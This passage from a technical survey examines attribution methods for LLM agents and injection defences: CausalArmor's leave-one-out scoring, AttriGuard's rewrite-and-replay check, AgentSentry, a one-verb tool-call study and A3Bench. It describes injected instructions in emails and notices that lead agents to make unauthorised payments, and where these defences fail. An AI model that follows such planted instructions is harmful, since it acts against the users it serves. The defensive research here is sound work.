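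The most useful components to test are those where at least one annotator did not mark the method's top sentence. If there were 16 components, drop-and-hold had one such case and leave-one-out and ContextCite had three each. The analyst could delete the method's choice in one set of reruns and the annotators' choice in another. If only deleting the method's choice stopped the action, the method would have found an influence that the annotators missed. If only deleting the annotators' choice stopped it, the annotators would have been right. If neither deletion stopped it, the analyst could delete both sentences together, in case either one alone is enough to cause the action.

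## CausalArmor: removal scores as a test for injected instructions

If researchers plant a sentence that changes an agent's action, they know which sentence mattered without asking annotators. Indirect prompt injection provides many such cases. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads while working for a user, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. If the agent makes a harmful call when the instruction is present and never without it, the instruction caused the call, and a faithful method should give it a high score.

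Failures are also easier to interpret when the cause is known. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains that a faithfulness result near zero on ordinary text could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test can't detect correct ones. The paper therefore adds pairs of sentences that differ by a single sentiment word, so the direction of the effect is known beforehand.

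Experiments that edit models' internal representations support treating injected text as a cause. Yu, Xing and colleagues made such edits in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) during attacks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic agent tasks and 629 security test cases. Edits at the position of the injected text made attacks less likely to succeed, while edits at random positions had little effect.

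### Comparing the request with each tool result

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out scores to defend against injected instructions. They expect the user's request to be the main reason for a legitimate call, and a tool result to be the main reason for one an attacker induced. Their software checks every privileged call an agent proposes, such as sending a message or writing a file, but not calls that only search or read.

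For the request and for each tool result, the software computes a leave-one-out score and divides it by the number of tokens in the agent's proposed output. It flags a tool result S if

score(S) > score(request) − τ.

The margin τ is 0 by default, so the software flags any tool result that outscores the request. A positive margin also flags results that score slightly below the request, and a negative margin flags only those that outscore it by a set amount. With the default margin, dividing by length doesn't change which results are flagged, because both scores have the same divisor. The system prompt, policies and tool definitions are treated as trusted and not scored. With *n* tool results, the check takes *n* + 2 runs, which a server can process as one batch.

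Here are some made-up scores for two proposed calls, each 40 tokens long. In the first, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill and typed in the account number. In the second, the user asked only for a summary of recent emails, but the proposed call would send a contract to a stranger.

| Proposed call | Unit removed | Fall in log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | Request, with the account number | 40 | 1.0 |
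| | Bill, with the amount | 20 | 0.5 |
| Send the contract | Request | 2 | 0.05 |
| | Email with the injected instruction | 80 | 2.0 |
| | Another email | 0 | 0 |

The payment goes ahead because the bill scores 0.5, which is less than the request's 1.0. With a margin of 0.6, the software would flag the bill, since 0.5 is more than 1.0 − 0.6. For the contract call, the software flags the first email even at the default margin.

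A second language model then rewrites the flagged tool result, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the request. The software also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged result, then the agent chooses its action again. Each tool result gets a single score, so the attribution doesn't show where in the email the instruction is, and the rewriting model has to find it.

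### Results on two benchmarks

In AgentDojo runs without an attack, the user's request generally scored well above the highest-scoring tool result. When an attack succeeded, the request's score fell sharply, often to around zero, and the injected tool result scored far higher. This drop is more informative than the request's high score in runs without an attack, because removing a request tends to disrupt a model's output whatever else the context contains.

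However, the text, the call and the user's wishes all differ between the two sets of runs. Failed attacks would allow a stricter comparison. If the agent made the authorised call despite an injected instruction, the instruction should score near or below zero for that call.

Kim and colleagues tested the defence with three agent models and three wordings of the attack. The table shows their results averaged over the wordings and includes PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result without computing scores.

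| Agent model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | CausalArmor | PromptArmor | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | CausalArmor | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 8.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 74.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 77.3% |

CausalArmor stopped nearly all the attacks, but so did cleaning every tool result, so the low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that the scores identified the right result. Agents completed 8 to 15 percentage points more of the harmless tasks with CausalArmor than with PromptArmor, which suggests that using the scores left at least some harmless results uncleaned. Part of the difference may come from the cleaning itself, since CausalArmor gives the rewriting model the agent's proposed call. The two stronger agents still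 completed six or seven percentage points fewer of the harmless tasks with CausalArmor than with no defence.

*DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing the security of agents, provided a harder test, in which the attacker was a language model that adapted to the conversation. On 115 retail customer-service tasks, repeated with five random seeds, CausalArmor cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini-3-Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. PiGuard, a classifier that is trained to recognise injected text and doesn't use attribution, let through 5.6% of attacks but reduced harmless task completion to 55.1%.

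The paper also proves an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

T · M · e^−(β + γ).

T is the number of steps and M the number of malicious actions available. On a log scale, β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the injected text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action. With 20 steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.45%. But the proof assumes that β and γ are positive at every step, and therefore that detection and cleaning have worked, so it is not evidence that the scores find the right passage.

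### Scores from a smaller model

Kim and colleagues computed the scores for these closed agents with Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They justify this proxy partly by citing the 0.94 correlation that *AttriBoT* found between models of different sizes on question answering.

CausalArmor also tests proxies with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, using Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion came close to the best achievable defence. Gemma models, which Google develops alongside Gemini, offered the best balance of speed and security.

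The test could do little to distinguish good proxies from bad ones. Only about one AgentDojo attack in 15 succeeded against Gemini-3-Pro without any defence, so even a proxy that detected nothing would have had a fairly low failure rate.

The "remaining open question", according to Kim and colleagues in their conference slides, *Causal Armor* (2026), is whether the proxy's scores match the larger model's. They couldn't compute scores for the closed models, so they tested only whether the proxy detected attacks. As with the planted answers in the AttnTrace experiments, a proxy can detect attacks without relying on the same passages as the agent. A small model may also follow injected instructions more readily than the agent does. If the agent ignored an injected instruction and made a call because of a company policy, the proxy could still give the injected instruction a high score for that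 call.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain closed ones, gives another reason to be cautious about a proxy's scores. It found that attention patterns become more alike across model sizes, but that this similarity does not imply matching attributions. An auditor with access to the agent's own probabilities should therefore at least check a sample of the proxy's scores against them.

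### Influence that stays in the agent's reasoning

In one of the banking tests, the user asks the agent to follow a landlord's notice. The notice announces a rent increase but also contains an injected instruction to send money elsewhere. After reading it, the agent plans that payment in its reasoning. When the software cleans only the notice, the agent still sends the money, because the plan remains in the context. When it also blanks out the reasoning, the agent looks up the scheduled rent payment instead.

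Averaged over all agents and attacks, 10.6% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 1.75% when CausalArmor cleaned the source but left the agent's earlier reasoning unmasked, and 0.29% when it also masked that reasoning. Cleaning the source was therefore enough to stop most attacks, but some of the injected instructions' influence persisted in the agent's earlier reasoning. Masking did not reduce the share of harmless tasks completed, which was 75.1% with masking and 74.6% without.

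This comparison is good evidence about causes because the software changed the reasoning and the agent then acted again. It also shows a weakness in the scores, because CausalArmor removes each tool result but leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place, and masks that reasoning only after flagging something. If the reasoning already contains the plan, the notice may get a low score, like the invoice whose account number the agent had copied into its reasoning.

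An auditor can't rely on searching the reasoning for copied instructions, either. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) studied chains of three agents that judged whether voters should recall Taiwanese officials, on a scale from −1 to +1. Only the first agent read ten social media comments that favoured recall. The later agents' judgments shifted towards recall by an average of 0.097 when they received the previous agent's judgment and its reasons, but by only 0.021 when they received the judgment alone.

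But only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations restated a claim from the comments. Hsu and colleagues found that the rest were more negative in tone than explanations written without the comments, and suggest that this tone passed on the comments' influence. These agents gave opinions and passed them to one another, so the figures may not apply to an agent that makes tool calls from its own reasoning. The results still show that text can pass on a source's influence without repeating any of its claims.

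### When a legitimate call looks like an attack

In the electricity example, the user typed in the account number. Suppose instead that the number is eight random digits and appears only in the bill. Without the number in the context, the log probability of the call falls by about 18.4 (8 × ln 10). That fall now occurs when the bill is removed, not when the request is removed, so the request's score drops from 1.0 to 0.54 and the bill's rises from 0.5 to 0.96. CausalArmor would now flag the bill, although the user asked for the same payment.

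Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence Is Not Authority* with 24 pairs of cases involving calendar invitations, Slack invitations, bank transfers and emails. The two cases in each pair had the same call and the same user permission, and differed only in whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool result. They found no public code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt the score from its published description.

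| Effect of moving the value to the tool result | Scores from Llama-3.3-70B | Scores from Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Call looks more like an attack | 24 of 24 cases | 24 of 24 cases |
| Decision changes from "allow" to "flag" (τ = 0) | 20 of 24 cases | 18 of 24 cases |
| Average change in the request's score | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Average change in the tool result's score | +0.75 | +0.48 |

These scores seem correct as attributions. The value had moved to the tool result, and the tokens for that value accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. The error is to infer an attack from a high score. A user can authorise a payment without knowing the account number, and the bill that supplies the number then has a large but legitimate influence on the call.

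The score contained some information about attacks. When Ahad and colleagues replaced the authorised call with one the user had not authorised, such as a transfer to a different person, the score looked more like an attack's on average. But the replacement changed the score less than moving the value did. No threshold separated the two kinds of call well. At the settings that flagged no authorised calls, the rule caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama's scores and 18 of 48 with Gemma's.

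The rebuilt defence also raised false alarms in ordinary tasks. In a separate check of 26 harmless decisions, it activated for 18 and cleaned 53 of 96 tool results. Task completion in the original tests could still be high because a harmless bill usually remains usable after cleaning. Task completion is therefore a poor measure of how often the scores single out the wrong passage.

### Weak and shared causes

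An injected instruction usually specifies the exact call that the agent makes, so its effect is large and easy to measure. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied weaker influences in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 constructed tasks. They added a note, labelled as coming from an untrusted source, that proposed a different tool or argument. The note lowered the log-odds of the correct choice by an average of 1.1 in four models, but raised the error rate only from 6.7% to 9.5% across five models. Counting blocked attacks would reveal little about an influence like this, because the agent usually makes the right call anyway.

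In another of their cases, a passage matters only when other evidence is missing. A user authorises two bags for a flight, but the agent's memory contains an old preference for four.

| In the context | Bags in Qwen3-4B's call |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and old preference | 2 |
| Old preference only | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

With the full context, the agent chose two bags, so an auditor looking for the cause of that call would be right to ignore the old preference. But when the authorisation was removed, the preference determined the number. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent would still act correctly after a failed lookup has to remove the authorisation too. Liao and colleagues found this pattern in 2.4% of their comparisons. In those cases, an error appeared after they removed valid evidence and disappeared when they also removed the unauthorised evidence.

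Kim and colleagues likewise caution that when several passages share influence, each one gets a weaker score. They suggest future work on scoring passages in groups.

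## AttriGuard and one-verb edits: rewriting the context instead of deleting it

When CausalArmor deletes a bill to test whether the bill caused a payment, it also deletes the account number. The payment then becomes unlikely whether the bill contained an instruction to the agent or only the number. A more selective edit would remove the instruction and keep the number.

Deletion can show what an agent would have done if a search had not returned a particular document, but other questions need different kinds of edits. To test this counterfactual, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one of ten documents from an agent's search results and replays the agent from that step.

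| Edit to an email the agent read | Question that a replay then answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the email | Would the agent have made the call if the email had never arrived? |
| Rewrite its commands as descriptions | Would the agent have made the call if the email had only informed it? |
| Change the account number | Did the number in the call come from this email? |

### Control effect

He and colleagues built AttriGuard around the idea of rewriting commands as descriptions. They want to separate calls that the user's task justifies from calls that needed more influence from tool results than the task warrants. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call *c* as

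CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H⁰),

where H is the actual context and H⁰ is a version in which the tool results still supply facts but no longer steer the agent. The formula has the same form as leave-one-out, but the removal operator takes out commands instead of whole passages.

Suppose the model makes a payment with probability 0.9 in the actual context. If the user asked for the payment and the bill only supplied the details, the probability might fall to 0.8 after the rewrite, for a control effect of 0.12. If an injected instruction caused the payment, the probability might fall to 0.001, for a control effect of 6.8.

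To construct H⁰, AttriGuard rewrites all tool results by the same rules, whatever call the agent has proposed. It does this because an analyst can't remove whatever made a particular call likely without already knowing what that was.

Closed models often don't provide the probabilities in this formula, so AttriGuard replays the step on the rewritten context and checks whether an equivalent call appears. This yes-or-no check loses a lot of information. If the agent sampled its tokens, the legitimate payment in the example would fail to reappear in one replay out of five, and a single replay could not distinguish that failure from an attack.

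### The same step, run twice

At each step, AttriGuard works as follows:

1. The agent proposes tool calls from the real context, but the software does not execute them yet.
2. A second language model rewrites any new tool results. The software keeps the rewritten versions for later steps.
3. The same agent receives the user's task, its own past actions and the rewritten tool results, and proposes calls again.
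4. If an equivalent call appears, the software executes the original one. If not, it blocks the call and returns a warning that tells the agent to focus on the user's task.

The agent always works from the original tool results, so a clumsy rewrite can block a legitimate call but can't corrupt its arguments.

AttriGuard keeps the past actions fixed so that the replay always starts from the same point in the task. But past actions can include text that the agent wrote, which AttriGuard reuses word for word. The agent regenerates its reasoning for the current step, but a plan from an earlier step stays in the context. If an injected instruction had already led the agent to write "next, I will pay account 4471", the agent might still make the payment in the replay, even though the instruction caused it. CausalArmor had a similar weakness until its software also masked the agent's reasoning.

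AttriGuard rewrites every tool result at once, so it needs only one replay per step. This also avoids a problem with leave-one-out, where removing one of two emails with the same instruction may not change the tool call because the other email is still there. However, AttriGuard's finding applies only to the tool results as a group. To find out which email mattered, an investigator would have to rewrite them separately, and a duplicate could then hide an email's effect again.

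### What the rewriting takes out

AttriGuard has three rewriting operations, which build on one another:

- **Level 1** turns structured data into prose. For example, `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- **Level 2**, the default, also turns commands into third-person descriptions. "You should send the report" turns into a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
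- **Level 3** also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

He et al. tested changes to the design with GPT-4.1-mini on AgentDojo tasks. The injected text imitated a message from the user and listed the available tools.

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (level 2) | 70.6% | 67.0% | 0% |
| Weaker rewriting (level 1) | 76.5% | 69.6% | 12.2% |
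| Stronger rewriting (level 3) | 67.6% | 67.4% | 0% |
| Exact match required | 64.7% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Agent works from rewritten results only | 61.8% | 54.3% | 0% |

The injected instruction was planted to cause the malicious call, so each successful attack at level 1 means the test missed a cause it should have found. Turning the data into prose left enough of the command in place for the model to make the malicious call again.

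No attack succeeded after level 2 rewriting, which removes the commanding tone. This doesn't establish that the tone caused the calls, because the level 2 prompt also includes an instruction for the rewriting model to delete any content described as a message from someone to the AI assistant. The attack in this test posed as such a message, so the improvement may come partly or entirely from deletion.

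Level 3 can also remove facts. In its prompt's example, an instruction to send a link to Morgan before enabling an account becomes "The text mentions enabling the account", which omits both the link and Morgan's name. If the user had asked the agent to send that link, the agent could not reproduce the call in the replay.

The last row of the table is further evidence that the rewriting loses useful information. When the agent had to work from the rewritten results, it completed fewer tasks, especially under attack.

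The differences on harmless tasks come from only a few cases. All the percentages in that column are multiples of 1/34, which suggests 34 tasks, so the default would have completed only two more than the version with exact matching. The percentages in the attack columns are consistent with 230 cases, of which the default would have completed 154 and the exact-matching version 145. The 12.2% of attacks that succeeded at level 1 would be 28 of the 230.

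Across four agent models, no standard AgentDojo attack succeeded against the default version of AttriGuard. Attackers who adapted their text to the defence succeeded in 7 to 10% of cases, far less often than against the other defences tested.

Even a perfect rewrite would leave some cases unresolved. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, the user has authorised the agent to act on the file's contents. A malicious item would then survive the replay because the user's request supports it. In their tests, He and colleagues excluded such cases. They argue that the attribution would be correct in these cases, and that the defender would need another way to check whether the list is authentic.

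### When two calls count as the same

AttriGuard first checks whether the replay contains a call to the same function. If it doesn't, the original call fails. If the function and arguments both match, apart from details such as formatting, the call passes. If only the function matches, AttriGuard uses another language model to decide whether the original call may go ahead, based on the user's task and both versions of the call.

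This flexibility is sensible, because an agent can word a payment note in many ways. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Models that varied their tool sequences completed fewer tasks correctly, but variation in the arguments was not clearly related to success.

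However, the judge's instructions also allow a call that is a logical step in the user's task, even if the replayed agent did something different. A call can therefore pass because it is plausible. If an attacker changed a transfer's recipient to a believable name, the judge might approve it even though the replayed agent had named someone else. Exact matching would avoid this error but block more legitimate calls.

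The replay can also make the same calls at different steps from the original run. For example, an agent might look up a flight and a hotel together in the original run, but look up the flight first and the hotel later in the replay. AttriGuard reduces such mismatches by telling the agent to make all independent calls together. Without that instruction, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.6% to 67.6%.

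### Differences that the replay itself creates

With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, AttriGuard reduced the completion rate for harmless travel tasks by about 20%. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each call must pass its own replay. If each call had a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, about 17% of tasks with 18 calls would have at least one false alarm.

He et al. blame the model's instability on long tasks, and Yagubyan's results support this. Of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B had the least consistent tool sequences (0.71) and GPT-4.1-mini had the most consistent (0.92). Yagubyan used a temperature of 1 and He et al. used 0, but a temperature of 0 may not make models much more consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that this setting never reduced the variation in agents' success rates between runs and sometimes increased it.

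The test needs a control for this variation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, provide one in a benchmark for diagnosing failed agent runs. A model picks one step of the failed run and proposes a different action. The software restores the earlier state, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

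success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action,

so the diagnosis gets no credit for failures that the agent would have recovered from anyway.

A similar control for AttriGuard would replay the step several times with the original tool results and several times with the rewritten ones. Suppose a payment reappears in 14 of 20 replays with the original results and in 13 of 20 with the rewritten ones. In that case the rewriting made little difference, yet a single replay with the rewritten results would have blocked the payment 35% of the time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which improves how agents manage their context, compares several samples from each version while holding the earlier steps fixed.

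*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses more replays than AttriGuard. Each time a tool returns a result, it reruns the agent on four versions of the context, varying the user's request and the tool results separately. No attack succeeded in its AgentDojo tests, and the false-positive rate on harmless cases was 2 to 5%. However, extra replays take more time, and AttriGuard's single replay already roughly triples the time per task.

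### Changing one verb

AttriGuard and AgentSentry both edit whole tool results, so it is hard to know which change made a call disappear. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed a single word. Their main experiments gave Qwen3-8B a programming task, a tool for writing files, and a request that began either "Save the function body" or "Explore the function body". Everything else, including the tool definition and the task, was identical.

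They used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). The model begins every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its output shows whether it will call a tool.

Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of prompts for each of seven models but kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the flip rate among those pairs is 100% by design. Results for Qwen3-8B on a separate set of 300 tasks are more informative. The last column gives the fall in log probability relative to an execution verb, calculated from the average probabilities.

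| Request | Tasks with a tool call | Average probability of a call | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution verb | 100% | 0.999 | |
| Neutral verb, such as "handle" | 86.7% | 0.855 | 0.16 |
| Task text alone | 32.3% | 0.331 | 1.1 |
| Analysis verb | 0% | 0.008 | 4.8 |

The measured importance of an execution verb therefore ranges from 0.16 to 4.8, depending on what replaces it. The figure for the task text alone is the closest to deletion. An auditor who saw only that figure would underestimate how completely a different verb could have prevented the call.

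The effect of a verb also depends on the available tool. With the file-writing tool, "Review" led to a call in 4% of requests. When the tool submitted reviews instead, "Review" led to a call in every request and "Write" in 34%. A score for "Review" therefore applies only to the prompt in which the analyst measured it.

### The rest of the prompt

Even an execution verb never produced a call without the surrounding instructions. Gong and colleagues removed parts of those instructions to see which parts mattered, and measured the average probability of a call on 200 tasks.

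| Instructions in the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| All (role, tool definition, call format) | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Without the call format | 0.0000006 | 0.0000000008 |
| Without the tool definition | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Call format only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The format template, which explains how to write a call, strongly inclines the model to make one. The tool definition makes the model more sensitive to the verb. Replacing the definition with neutral text of the same length preserved only part of this sensitivity, so the content of the definition matters as well as its length.

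For a neutral verb, applying leave-one-out to these averages gives the format template a score of about 14 and the tool definition −0.1. For an analysis verb, the definition scores −4.7, because removing it makes a call much more likely. The template's high score is correct, since the model hardly ever makes a call without it. But the template is the same in both prompts of a pair, so it can't explain why the model made a call in one and not the other.

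### A default that some verbs suppress

Gong and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3-8B for the decision to call the tool. They copied the model's internal state from an execution prompt into the matching analysis prompt, at one layer and only at the last position before the answer. At layer 24, this made the model call the tool on all 200 held-out analysis prompts. They also computed the average difference between the two states as a single vector. Adding this vector produced calls on all the analysis prompts, and subtracting it stopped all the calls on execution prompts.

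In longer customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the same vector stopped 37% of the calls, and adding it produced calls at 70% of the points where the model would otherwise have answered in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The evidence suggests that the prompt makes a tool call the default and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress it, rather than "write" switching it on. Gong and colleagues broke down the computation in the layers just before the decision into 655,360 features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. Features that were more active for analysis verbs accounted for most of the difference. Disabling five of them raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%, while the rate was 2.5% after disabling five random suppressing features from the same layers. Most analysis prompts still produced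 no call, so these five features are only part of the mechanism.

### Testing attribution scores on the pairs

The two prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, so the verb must cause the different decisions. This gives researchers a known cause in an ordinary request, without an attacker's instruction that stands out from the surrounding text.

Comparing the verb's score across the pair would be a better test of a method than requiring it to rank the verb first. A faithful leave-one-out score for "write" may be modest, because the model often makes the call even when the verb is missing. On the averages above, removing an execution verb lowers the log probability of a call by 1.1, while removing an analysis verb raises it by 3.7. A leave-one-out score should therefore be positive for "write" and negative for "discuss". Attention weights would fail this test because they are never negative.

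Researchers would also need to avoid using one prompt of the pair as the integrated gradients baseline for the other. The verb would be the only token that changed, so it would automatically get all the attribution, and the method would pass even if its scores were useless with an ordinary baseline. The pairs also test only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool or arguments it chooses.

Gong and colleagues used integrated gradients to score connections between the model's internal components, not parts of the prompt, so they did not run such a test. It is unclear whether anyone else has since tested attribution scores on these pairs.

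*Cited but Unused* offers the closest comparison, though it changed facts instead of verbs. It replaced a value, often a date, everywhere it appeared in the supplied passages and asked the question again. The model's answer depended on the passages if it gave the new value, and on memory if it gave the old one. Leave-one-out distinguished the two cases only weakly, and ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim, did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B. According to the paper, this is because deleting a passage weakens the support for every possible answer at once, whereas changing a value forces a choice between two.

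Substitutions can affect the model in other ways, though. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The larger Qwen2.5-14B objected to the altered source in about a quarter of cases. An early version of the experiment left the original value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

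Account numbers are easier to change because one string of digits looks much like another. In the payment example, an analyst could change the number in document A, leave document B alone and see which number the agent pays. This edit might show which copy the agent used, which masking can't do. But the documents would then disagree, and the agent might ask the user which one is right instead of paying.

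## A3Bench: attribution methods on 1,396 questions about agent actions

Testing an attribution method by editing the context and running the agent again takes a new experiment for every call. A benchmark takes less work. Annotators read the record of a run and mark the passages behind an action, and researchers can then score any method against those marks. Liu and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a cancelled airline reservation, built such a benchmark, A3Bench, in September 2026. Its runs come from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and from AgentDojo.

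| Kind of question | Number | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 354 | Which policy clause governed the action? |
| Parameter source | 355 | Where did a value in the call come from? |
| Failure propagation | 345 | How did an earlier failure lead to the action? |
| Unsafe behaviour | 342 | What led to a harmful action? |

GPT-4.1 was the acting model for 1,141 of the questions, and Qwen3.5-9B for the other 255. For GPT-4.1, the median action follows 23 steps, and its source is five steps back.

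### One cancellation, two questions

Each answer in A3Bench consists of one source (the step where the basis for the queried part of the action first takes effect) and any later steps that carry that basis forward. In one of the runs, a customer asks to cancel a flight booked by mistake. The third column below gives the published answer to the policy question, and the fourth applies the same definitions to a question about the reservation number.

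| Step | Event | Which policy governed the cancellation? | Where did the number come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Policy: obtain an explicit "yes" before changing a booking | Source | |
| 4 | Customer gives reservation number 3RK2T9 | | Source |
| 7 | Agent asks the customer to confirm cancelling 3RK2T9 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| 8 | Customer agrees and repeats the number | Intermediate | Intermediate |
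| 9 | Agent calls `cancel_reservation` with 3RK2T9 | Action | Action |

A method that produces a single ranking for the call can't put both the policy clause and the customer's message first, so it will get at least one of the two questions wrong even if it measures influence accurately.

### Writing the answers

GPT-5.6 drafted the answers, and people experienced with agent systems reviewed them. Two reviewers then audited the sources and agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions they both checked. Agreeing was easier because they were judging proposed answers rather than finding the sources independently.

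At least one reviewer flagged the source for 246 of the 1,396 questions (17.6%). Liu and colleagues found no clear mistakes among these, only other reasonable sources, and the reviewers settled each case by discussion. In the cancellation example, the customer asks for a full refund and mentions having booked only about ten hours earlier. If the airline also has a rule about recent bookings, that rule is as reasonable a source for the cancellation as the one about confirmation. The advantages reported below remained without the flagged questions.

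### A gradient that depends on the question

Liu and colleagues also propose an attribution method that takes the question as an input. It runs on a small open model instead of the acting model:

1. Write an alternative to the actual call, using a template for that kind of question. For a parameter question, the alternative is to act without committing to the value. For a policy question, it is to put off the call and keep working through the policy's preconditions.
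2. Show the small model the history, followed by a multiple-choice question about whether to take the alternative or make the actual call. Repeat with the labels A and B swapped.
3. Subtract the logit of the alternative's label from the logit of the actual call's label, and average the two results to get *J*.
4. For each token *i* in the history, add up the absolute values of the coordinates of ∂*J*/∂xᵢ. Call the sum *a*ᵢ.
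5. Multiply by the token's relevance to the question: *w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · exp(*R*ᵢ / τ). *R*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words.
6. Score each step by the sum of its *w*ᵢ divided by the square root of its number of tokens.

The temperature τ controls how much relevance affects the weight of a token's gradient. If one token has a similarity of 0.5 and another has 0.1, the first token's gradient gets about 55 times the weight of the second's at τ = 0.1, the value chosen for two of the three small models. At τ = 1, the value for the third, it gets 1.5 times the weight.

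The relevance factor depends only on the words in the history and the question, so it would be the same even if the agent had ignored the passage. The gradient reflects how a small model answers a multiple-choice question about the call, which may differ from how the agent produced the call. Like attention weights, the scores have no sign.

The alternatives are also held to a looser standard than those of Tan and colleagues, which had to correct the model's course. The A3Bench templates describe alternatives for every question, but no one checked whether an agent could have followed them.

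### Results on three small models

Liu and colleagues set aside 100 of the GPT-4.1 questions for tuning and tested the methods on the other 1,041. For each method, the table gives the share of questions where the annotated source ranked first and, in brackets, the share where it ranked in the top five. Revealing is Qian and colleagues' step-by-step method.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Average passes through the model |
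|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-conditioned gradient | 0.38 (0.84) | 0.57 (0.87) | 0.54 (0.81) | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Leave-one-out | 0.45 (0.68) | 0.32 (0.56) | 0.34 (0.57) | 41 forward |
| ContextCite | 0.42 (0.64) | 0.38 (0.59) | 0.37 (0.61) | 64 forward |
| Revealing | 0.26 (0.61) | 0.001 (0.49) | 0.07 (0.59) | 41 forward |

With Granite and SmolLM, the new method performs much better than the others. With Qwen, leave-one-out ranks the source first more often, although the new method more often ranks it in the top five. The new method takes 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per question, while the others take 6.1 to 16 seconds.

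Revealing's score of 0.001 with Granite corresponds to one question out of 1,041. A random ranking of 40 units would get about 26 right, so the method's errors must be systematic. The most likely explanation is that a unit that is almost never the answer ranks first nearly every time. That unit may well be the opening of the system prompt, because without any context the model gives any particular call a tiny probability, and almost any text about the task raises it. The source is in Granite's top three for 42% of the questions, which fits this explanation. If it is right, leaving the opening unit out of the ranking would greatly improve the score.

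### What knowing the question is worth

The three older methods scored the whole call without receiving the question, so each produced the same ranking whether the question was about the policy or the reservation number. Liu and colleagues built up their own method one component at a time, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table uses mean reciprocal rank, in which a question scores 1 if the source ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

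| Method | Qwen | Granite | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three older methods | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gradient of the whole call, summed over each step | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The same, divided by the square root of length | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| With the contrast from the question | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With relevance to the question as well | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Without the question, the gradient does slightly better than the older methods on two models and much worse on the third. More than half of the new method's lead with Granite and SmolLM therefore comes from access to the question. The rest depends on the length adjustment, since the simple sum does worse than the best older method on all three models.

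An analyst could also tailor leave-one-out to the question, without extra runs, by scoring only the reservation number or only the function name. The A3Bench experiments used the older methods in their original form, so they did not test this.

A3Bench also ran every method on models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, although GPT-4.1 had chosen the actions. Leave-one-out's low scores could come from the method, the small models, or the answers.

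Liu and colleagues also tested whether the new method's ranking depends on the question it is given. They chose 40 runs in which two kinds of question about the same action have different sources, and 40 in which questions about two values in the same call have different sources. They gave the method the original question, a vague question, or the other valid question, and always scored the ranking against the original question's source.

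| Question given to the method | Two kinds of question | Two values in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| Vague, such as which step was the source of the action | 0.510 | 0.228 |
| The other valid question | 0.355 | 0.180 |

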